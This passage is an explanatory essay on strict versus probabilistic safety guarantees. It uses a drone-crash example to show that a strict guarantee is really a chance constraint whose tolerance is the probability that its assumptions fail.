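Perhaps the best argument against strict limits is that a promise to meet one can be true and still mislead. Suppose one manufacturer promises that its drone will never crash if gusts stay below 15 metres per second, and another promises at most one crash in 10,000 flights. If gusts exceed 15 metres per second on one flight in 1,000, and half of those flights end in a crash, the first drone crashes once in 2,000 flights. That is five times the rate the second manufacturer allows, although the first promise sounds stronger.

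The two kinds of promise are closer than they look. Let $A$ be the event that all the assumptions behind a strict guarantee hold. A violation can then occur only when $A$ fails, so

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le\Pr(\text{not }A).$$

For the first drone, this gives a bound of one crash in 1,000 flights. A strict guarantee is therefore also a chance constraint, whose tolerance is the probability that the assumptions fail. A manufacturer that publishes only the guarantee omits this probability.

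The second manufacturer's figure has assumptions too. Confirming it with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 flights without a crash, and the result applies only if later flights resemble the tests. A designer can use weather records to estimate the risk that an assumption about wind will fail. That risk is much harder to estimate for an assumption that another agent won't do something it could gain from, because the agent can behave well throughout the tests and break the assumption afterwards.
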